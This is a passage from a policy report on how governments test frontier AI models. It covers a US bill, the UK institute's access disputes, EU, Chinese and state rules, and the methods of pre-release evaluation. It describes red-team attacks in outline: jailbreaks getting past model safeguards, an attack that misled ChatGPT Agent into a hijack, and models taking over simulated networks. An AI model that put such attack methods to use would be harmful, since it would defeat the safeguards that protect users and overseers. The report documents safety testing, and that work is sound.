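| Secure AI Act | The NSA, with at least 21 days' access | Nobody, under this bill | There is no approval decision to review |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | The commerce secretary, temporarily | The secretary's order |

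The FRONTIER Act would put the heaviest duties on developers that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says each of these developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A verifier that found a catastrophe was imminent would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary.

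A company that chooses its own examiner has a reason to prefer a lenient one. The House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), tries to counter this by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry. A verifier must also lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer failed to act. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* predicts that the market will attract former engineers from the big AI companies, insurers, and staff from government safety institutes. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

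The secretary could suspend a model's release, its development or its use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and expire after 90 days, so a model could be suspended for 135 days before the secretary had to make a new finding. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in which the model helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight or escaped control. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive every order.

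If this bill had been law in June, Anthropic would have known the accusation against Fable and had somewhere to contest it. But the bill makes its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model *because of imminent catastrophic risk*. An administration could cite another reason, such as keeping sensitive technology from foreigners, and use export controls again. The commerce secretary would also appoint the official who licenses the verifiers, which would give the White House a way to influence them.

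The Senate has been working on its own version. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September that negotiators wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models and to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, and that their draft would override state AI laws. Two days later Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a letter urging senators to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards and to require independent audits. The groups also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties like those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so its value depends partly on whether federal officials would enforce it even against companies they like.

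## How Britain, the European Union and other authorities get access

The White House's secret framework left outsiders unsure whether American developers could show new models to foreign governments. In September 2026 Britain learned that this could depend on what the American government wanted at the time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can test models only with their developers' consent. The European Union and China legally require companies to cooperate, and some American states require them to disclose what they know about their models' dangers.

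### Britain's institute works by consent

AISI is not a regulator and has no legal right to see a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, explains that voluntary cooperation leaves a developer free to withhold a new model until release, keep an incident to itself, or go ahead with a release when its own safety assessment is more favourable than the government's.

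AISI has money and skilled people. Its budget of £66 million a year is part of £360 million in government backing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In October the government promised it another £120 million, nearly twice its current annual budget, and £100 million for a new laboratory working on biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same package was also meant to help British AI companies grow, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

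Some of the AI Security Institute's senior staff came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, according to the institute. People with this background know how developers work and what to ask them for, but they may also find it easier to see a developer's point of view. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, so it is a partner of a company whose models it assesses.

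Britain has gained access to models by cooperating with developers. The Star reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and that it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The European Union did not get the model for testing, although it had a law on frontier models and was preparing to enforce it.

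AISI also publishes much more than its American counterpart now does, including results for named models and a report on wider trends. A tester that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to go easy on them, because an offended developer could be slower to share its next model. AISI's account of the July incident shows little sign of this, since it named Claude Mythos 5 as the model mainly responsible.

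Britain's AI Security Institute needs no permission to test models whose weights are public. It found that recent open models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If American companies stopped cooperating, Britain could still use open models to study such abilities a few months after they appeared in closed ones.

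### When the White House wanted to go first

On 9 September 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI had been unable to test Anthropic's newest model before release. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, both in the US and abroad.

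The reason became clearer two weeks later, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

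The American argument has some merit. A model that is very good at hacking is dangerous in the wrong hands, and each additional organisation with access is another possible source of a leak. But that risk is small if testers use the model on the developer's computers and never receive its weights. The delay also meant that Britain's defenders would learn later what attackers might soon be able to do.

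If the August framework had clearly forbidden companies to share models with AISI, the White House probably wouldn't have needed to ask them not to. Officials may have been reminding companies of a rule that outsiders can't read, or adding a new one. Most reports describe a request, but *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes an order. After what happened to Anthropic in June, a company might not have seen much difference between a request and an order.

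On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and would again let American developers show AISI their models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and says the decision covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the White House nor the two companies it had asked to hold back immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment.

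The reversal came 32 days after Kelly's report. Although that is quick for diplomacy, it is a long time in the AI industry, where Anthropic had a successor to Mythos 5.1 by November. A tester that gets a model a month late may still learn something useful about it, but probably too late to influence the release.

AISI therefore depends on the goodwill of both the American government and the developers. A company that wants British testers to see its model may still refuse them access if the American government objects. So Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 is weak evidence that it had lost interest in outside scrutiny.

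A British law might not have helped much. If Parliament had required developers to give AISI access before releasing a model in Britain, the duty would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations. A broader law could have covered it, but Anthropic would then have had to disobey either the British or the American government, and the American government can do it far more harm. The Commons committee noted that most advanced models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. British ministers would still have to argue their case with Washington, though a law would strengthen their position.

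### Whether Britain will legislate

British ministers have promised to consider legislation but have not said what it would contain. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. The government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*). The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

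Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. In a letter to the Commons committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

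In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison fits AISI's expertise better than its powers, because those inspectors could enter a working mill without the owner's permission, while AISI has to be invited.

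Butcher says that planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the requirements on operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and hospitals, to report security breaches related to AI. The government would learn more about attacks, but the duty would fall on these operators, not on AI developers.

The Commons committee's report of 18 November identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and to restrict or halt their use. It also finds too little control over what developers do with models before release, and insufficient safeguards for releases that cannot be undone, such as those of open-weight models. It recommends filling every gap and suggests that Britain might need several approaches at once, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

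Prime Minister Burnham has put much of his effort into an international agreement. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on principles that include transparency and independent verification of AI development. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he quoted a letter from AISI. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Unlike the developers, AISI sells no models, though it has learned much of what it knows by testing theirs.

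Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027. An agreement there would also need American support to make AISI's access more secure.

### The European Union's legal powers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives officials the clearest legal power to examine a frontier model. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI cover models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm across the European market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so officials may hear about a model while it is still in training.

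Developers must test these models, including by red-teaming, and assess and reduce their systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow it must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risks, and Meta refused to sign.

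Under that chapter, a developer must send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the developer thinks the remaining risks are acceptable. It is due by the time the model goes on the European market. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it provides an interim report on time.

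The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, so a developer could send it in the morning and launch the model that afternoon, before officials had finished reading. The code therefore gives the AI Office information at about the time of release, while the American and British arrangements can let officials test the model well before then.

The developer and outside evaluators do the testing before release. The chapter requires independent external evaluations, with two main exceptions. A developer may skip them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal, because few organisations can test for every danger the chapter covers: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

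Under the chapter, developers should also give evaluation teams adequate time, computing power and information about the model. Where appropriate, they should provide a version with as few safeguards as possible and some view of its inner workings. This is closer to what testers say they need than the access most of them have had. But "adequate" and "appropriate" are open to interpretation, and the developer is the first to decide what they mean.

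The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough to judge whether a developer has complied, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require access through the kind of connection business customers use, or through other technical means, including the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

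The European Union can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's August revenue rate, the maximum fine would be $1.95 billion.

No frontier developer appears to have paid such a fine so far. The Commission has had the power to impose one for only four months, and it must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. These steps give companies protections that Anthropic lacked in June, but they also make the procedure a poor way to deal with a model that could cause serious harm within days.

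The EU's power over AI developers comes from its market. A developer that wants European customers has to comply with EU law, but one that keeps a model for its own staff or a few American partners has much less reason to. For example, Britain got access to Mythos Preview by asking for it, while EU law gave officials no comparable chance to test the model before the developer chose to offer it in Europe.

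### China's checks before launch

China is the only authority covered here that requires companies to complete an official procedure before launching an AI service to the public. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is formally a filing, but in practice it resembles approval, because the regulator must accept it before the service can launch.

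The company first assesses its own service, usually by following a technical standard. It collects test questions, checks its training data and submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, which can try the service itself. The 2024 version of the standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

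To test how well the service avoids those risks, a company must ask it at least 1,000 questions from the company's test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also asks questions that the service should refuse, and the service must refuse at least 95% of them. Another test checks that it does not refuse too many harmless questions.

A model could pass all of these checks and still be able to break into a company's network. None of the five groups is devoted to hacking, biological weapons or loss of control, and the refusal tests measure a model's safeguards, not its abilities. A harmless model, meanwhile, could fail because it discusses Chinese politics too freely. China's regulator has strong powers to stop a launch but uses them mainly to control content.

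Companies also need not file a model under these rules if they don't offer it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese government-backed safety framework issued in September 2025 covers other dangers, including loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about weapons, but it is guidance and has no comparable requirement to test a model before launch.

### Disclosure and audits in American states

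California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish information they might otherwise keep private. Its main duties apply only to companies above its revenue threshold that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would count as a systemic risk in Europe but would not trigger those duties in California.

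California requires a covered company to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can report that none were, because California does not require it to let the state or anyone else test the model.

Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. These summaries are unusually valuable because laws that apply on release can miss a model that its developer never releases. The office still relies on what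 developers tell it.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its August revenue rate. Publicity and the risk of further lawsuits probably give large developers a stronger reason to comply.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. The Act's duties begin on 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

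Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit. An auditor can check whether a company followed its safety plan, which the public can't do by reading the plan. But Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 between April and November 2026, and an auditor who came once a year could have missed all four releases. An annual audit is therefore better suited to checking whether a company's procedures work than to deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

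### Joint tests between institutes

Governments that lack AISI's staff or its relations with developers can learn from those that have them. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Late in 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits fairly well, since the network's joint exercises have mostly assessed the testing methods themselves.

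In the first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same kinds of test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights were already public. They wanted to see how small differences in method changed the results. A later exercise tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. A safeguard that works in English can fail in another language, and translating the questions or marking the answers automatically can introduce errors.

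A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on hacking. Agents are harder to compare because they take many steps, and changing their tools or the number of attempts can alter the score.

This work makes it easier for one government to trust another's results, which could spare developers from repeating similar tests in every country. The network can agree on how to test, but each member still needs its own law or a developer's consent to get access to a new model. The dispute in September showed that even two close allies may disagree about who should go first.

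### The systems compared

In the table, "stop a release" includes withdrawing a model after its launch.

| Jurisdiction | Voluntary or compulsory | Before or after release | Who tests | What becomes public | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Formally voluntary | Both | The Commerce Department's centre and security agencies | Very little since the centre stopped publishing | The Commerce Department, through export controls |
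| Britain | Voluntary | Both | AISI | Many of AISI's results and some incident reports | AISI cannot |
| European Union | Compulsory; the code is a voluntary way to comply | Developers test before release; officials mainly afterwards | Developers, outside evaluators and, if needed, the AI Office | Summaries of some developers' reports | The Commission, after a formal procedure |
| China | Compulsory for many public services | Before public launch | The company, with checks by the internet regulator | Lists of accepted services | The internet regulator |
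| California and New York | Compulsory for large developers | Disclosure around release; incident reports afterwards | Developers, with outsiders if they choose | Safety plans and information about new models | Nobody, under these two laws |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Compulsory audit | Once a year, whatever the release date | An independent auditor checks the developer | Depends on the audit rules | The audit itself blocks nothing |

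## How a government test is carried out

In October 2024 the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The model is long out of date, but the technical report by US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) describes each step, and later tests have gone much the same way. Testers decide which dangers to look for, get access to the model, choose tasks, help the model perform at its best, score it and report to the developer. They can test again if the developer then makes fixes.

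### Deciding what to look for

A test starts from a threat model, an account of who might do harm with the AI model and how. For Sonnet, the institutes looked at biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and they tested the safeguards separately. The British institute divided hacking into nine skills and assessed six. It left out malicious software, knowledge of critical infrastructure, and social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so a low score would not have shown that Sonnet was useless to a fraudster.

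The British testers also rated each task by the skill needed to complete it. The scale runs from a technical non-expert, such as a software engineer with no security training, through an apprentice with one to three years' experience, up to a well-resourced state. No task required more skill than a veteran security expert has, so the test could show whether Sonnet might help a beginner but not whether it would help a foreign intelligence agency.

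The British institute used 47 hacking tasks. Fifteen came from a public competition, so the testers could see how human competitors had done, but public tasks and their solutions may have been in a model's training data. Specialists wrote the other 32 privately to reduce that risk and to imitate particular kinds of misuse.

### What each level of access adds

The model's weights can stay on the developer's servers while testers send requests remotely. Charnock and colleagues describe precautions that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything a tester does.

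Black-box access is enough for question sets and most hacking exercises. Testers with this access most often want a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. This version shows them what the model can do and also helps them test the safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences.

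"Without safeguards" can also mean only that the developer has switched off the filters around a model, leaving in place the refusals it learned in training. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the hacking ability of American models this way for comparison. If a model refused part of a task, its score would have understated what it could do.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A tester who can read that reasoning has a better chance of telling whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because it declined to help, since the answer alone looks wrong in both cases.

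Grey-box access can greatly reduce the sampling a test needs. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who sees only outputs would need 1,000 attempts on average to see it once. A tester who can also see the probabilities the model assigns to each word can estimate directly how likely that answer is.

Testers also ask to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. This can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, and it imitates what someone who stole the model, or any user of an open-weight model, could do. Charnock and colleagues list simple fine-tuning under grey-box access, and fine-tuning in which testers also choose what the training rewards under white-box access only.

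White-box testers can examine and alter the model's internal activity, which sometimes reveals abilities or weaknesses that questioning the model has not. White-box access is also the riskiest kind for the developer, because someone who has it may be able to reconstruct valuable parts of the design.

Records of the developer's earlier tests are easier to provide and can save testers days of work. Testers can see which attacks the company has already tried and whether its results conflict with their own. Companies don't always share these records. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which the evaluator METR received only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

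Even with good access, testers can do only limited work if they have little time. Britain's institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues think testers with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tools and find mainly obvious problems. During a longer test, however, the developer may change the model so much that the testers' version no longer matches the one it releases.

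### Choosing the kind of test

| Kind of test | What it measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Knowledge and problem-solving | Cheap to run, but experts must write and check the questions |
| Hacking challenge | One skill, or a few together | Experts' time to build it, and moderate computing power |
| Cyber range | Whether a model can join many steps into a whole attack | Building a realistic network, and far more computing power |
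| Expert probing | How much human help a model needs | A specialist's attention throughout |
| Trial with people | Whether people do better with the model than without it | Participants, facilities and months of work |
| Red-teaming of safeguards | How hard it is to get past refusals and filters | Skilled attackers' time, often for weeks |

For biology, the American institute gave Sonnet 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, such as how to fix a faulty procedure. A computer can mark such a test quickly, but a model can do well by eliminating wrong answers. When the institute tested OpenAI's o1 model, it rewrote 200 questions so that the model had to supply its own answers, and o1's scores generally fell (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Some of o1's errors were tiny, such as an answer of 380 for the length of a piece of DNA, which was marked wrong because the correct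 length was 379.

Even question sets become expensive if testers ask every question many times. The institute asked o1 each of 33 questions about cloning DNA twenty times, and the model's most frequent answers were as accurate as those of human experts. Doing the same with a set of 600 questions would have required 12,000 answers from each model, and the institute did not do so because of the cost.

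Cyber ranges use far more computing power. The Last Ones, the British range on which Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed, allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The Chinese company DeepSeek charges $1.74 per million tokens of new input to its V4 Pro model. At that price, an attempt that used the full allowance would cost $174, though re-reading earlier text is much cheaper and other developers charge more. A government can therefore afford ten attempts. Building the network probably costs much more than running tests on it.

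Expert probing tests what a person and a model can do together, which is a common way to use a model. When Sonnet failed a hacking task, British testers sometimes described the security flaw to it and let it try again, or corrected it when it got stuck. A model that needs one hint is more useful to a competent criminal than one that needs twenty, but an automated test would give both a score of zero.

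Only a trial with people directly measures uplift, the extra help a model gives its users. The American institute said in its o1 report that, without such trials, it remained uncertain how the model's biology scores translated into real risk. But these trials take too long to fit into a week of early access. By the time Hong and colleagues published their trial with novices, the models it tested were no longer the newest. Governments therefore have to rely on faster tests before a release and learn about uplift later.

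### Getting the model's best performance

For hacking and software tasks, the institutes turned Sonnet into an agent. Their software sent it the task, a list of tools and a record of its progress. Sonnet replied with its next action, and the software carried it out on an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the record. This cycle repeated until Sonnet succeeded or reached the step limit.

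Faults in this software can look like weaknesses in the model. The institutes therefore did a trial run on a separate set of tasks, read the records and fixed what went wrong before running the full test. They still missed some problems. In a few hacking tasks, ambiguous instructions led the agent to submit the hidden data in the wrong format after finding it. British staff found these cases by hand and counted them as successes.

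The o1 test needed more repairs because OpenAI had supplied an early version of the model that had trouble using tools. The institutes adapted their software, ran all the tests, fixed the remaining faults and ran everything again. Even so, the British institute said it had too little time to find the upper limit of o1's hacking ability.

Tools can change the result as much as repairs do. Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but slightly better than them when it had a programming tool and some standard biology software. Biologists use such software every day, so the score with tools is more realistic.

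Testers also have to decide when to stop. In the o1 test, most models had nearly stopped solving new tasks well before the limit of 100 messages, but o1 continued to solve more. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that raising the limits on computing power changed how capable agents seemed, how difficult a task they could solve and how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving. Two institutes could therefore test the same model on the same tasks and get different results only because one allowed more computing power.

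### How the number of attempts changes the result

If a model succeeds at a hacking task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts, that chance is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
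| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

Two testers can accurately report opposite results for the same model if they allow it different numbers of attempts at a task. A tester who allows one attempt will probably report that the model can't do the task, while one who allows 20 will probably report that it can.

The right number depends on the threat model. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can try many times and easily check whether each attempt worked. If each attempt cost $50, an invented price, our model with a 5% success rate would cost them $1,000 per success on average. Someone attacking a guarded network may get only one attempt before setting off an alarm. The institutes gave Sonnet and o1 ten attempts at each hacking task and usually reported the share of tasks the model solved at least once, because a user could often check the result and retry.

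The formula works for one task at a time, but can greatly overestimate success when applied to an average. On Cybench, a set of 40 public hacking challenges, o1 succeeded in 34.5% of all its attempts. If its chance of success had been 34.5% on every task, it would have solved about 98% of them within ten attempts. It actually solved 18 tasks, or 45%, because it could do some tasks nearly every time but failed all ten attempts at each of the other 22. Extra attempts help most with tasks that a model can only just do.

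### Scores and comparisons

To interpret the models' scores, the institutes compared them with human results, including those of biologists with doctorates and the times of competitors in hacking contests. No model in the o1 test solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was finishing a cyber range that would take an expert about 20 hours.

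The institutes also compared each new model with models the public could already use, because a release adds little danger if an equally capable model is already available. The table's figures come from the two technical reports and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best model compared with it | o1 | Best model compared with it |
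|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| British hacking tasks at non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| British software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |

Neither model was a large advance. o1 did best on Cybench, where it solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three more in cryptography. In the Sonnet test, the institutes had tuned their software mainly for Anthropic's models, which may have inflated Sonnet's results. They accepted this because they were more worried about missing a dangerous improvement than about exaggerating one.

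Small differences in the table mean very little. Sonnet had scored 57% at improving machine-learning models, but when it was among the models compared with o1 a few weeks later, no comparison model scored above 49%. On the British apprentice-level hacking tasks, Sonnet's score rose from 36% of 14 tasks to 46% of 13, which probably means it solved six tasks instead of five. The o1 report gives two scores for o1 on those tasks, 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results.

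The o1 test used expert judgment as well as numerical results. Hacking specialists from the NSA and CISA read records of the model's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were and where the model might help with real attacks. Defenders of government testing say companies lack this kind of knowledge.

### Reporting, repairs and retests

The institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their findings before each release and published most of the results afterwards, though the British institute kept its biology findings private. In both technical reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release, a decision that stayed with the company.

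Sonnet's built-in safeguards needed repairs, because publicly known jailbreaks got past them in most of the American institute's tests and the British institute also got past them routinely. By 2025 the institutes went beyond reporting such weaknesses and worked with developers for months, attacking a safeguard, waiting for the repair and attacking again.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes one such collaboration. In May 2025 the British institute began attacking the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT from helping with biological weapons, and continued through two product launches, in July and August. OpenAI supplied unreleased safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitored conversations, and switched off the system that bans suspicious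 accounts.

The two teams met about once a week. The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, its enforcement and the training of its filters. Near the end, the testers could still find attacks that worked across the whole system, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings. An ordinary user who tried them would probably have lost their account before finishing.

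CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, was faster. The centre had early access to learn how the product worked, then attacked it in July 2025, after its release. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. CAISI combined them with a method of misleading the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let an intruder control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

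Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards, and real-time access to the filters' scores. The testers found several ways to disguise forbidden requests. Anthropic could fix some of these individually, but one general jailbreak led it to redesign the structure of its safeguards. A one-off test would not have been enough, because only a retest could show whether the redesign worked.

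The companies wrote these accounts themselves and had a strong incentive to choose successful examples. CAISI and the British institute publicly endorsed the accounts, which makes the basic facts credible. Neither account gives success rates for the same attacks before and after the repairs, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. Still, the collaborations are the best evidence that government testing can make a product safer, because they led to specific repairs.

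### Testing Chinese models without consent

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own servers. It first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It finished its report on 8 July. Testers can take as long as they like with a downloaded copy, but the public already has access to the model when they start.

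Independent testing can correct a developer's claims. According to DeepSeek's figures, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) estimated the gap at about eight months. DeepSeek had chosen which results to report, while CAISI committed in advance to nine benchmarks, two of which had non-public questions. V4 Pro scored 44% on one of those two, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two models scored nearly the same in mathematics.

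CAISI combined the scores using a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and calculates the probability of success as 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

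A single figure like this is convenient, but it depends on which subjects are included and how much weight each one gets. CAISI weighted hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. A government worried only about hacking should look at the hacking scores.

CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, was more openly political. It covered three models and 19 benchmarks, and measured both the models' performance and how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

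CAISI has a duty to promote American AI, which is a reason to read its comparisons with care. But it has published some results that favour Chinese developers. It found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than other Chinese open models. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. But it never refused any of ten tasks that required building a working attack, which suggests that its safeguards respond more to stated bad intentions than to the danger of the task itself.

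In June 2026, CAISI reportedly received orders to stop publishing. The GLM-5.2 report and the results of a joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 both came out the next month, so the orders may not have applied to Chinese models at first.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and before the weights were due to be released. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, a 32-step test, in one of ten attempts. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. If the institutes had run the test only once, they would probably have missed that Kimi K3 could take over a small, weakly defended network by itself.

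Because anyone can download an open model, two governments can also check each other's work. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the British institute compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on 70 narrow hacking tests and found it closest to Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI ran its own hacking tests and also judged it similar to Opus 4.6. The two institutes share methods and sometimes work together, so their agreement isn't fully independent. Still, outsiders can't make even this check on an unreleased model that only one government has seen.

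## What a government test can and cannot verify

Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in April, which showed Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that the model was capable of it. Earlier models failed on the same network, but this showed only that AISI's staff had not got them to succeed with the tools, time and computing power they used.

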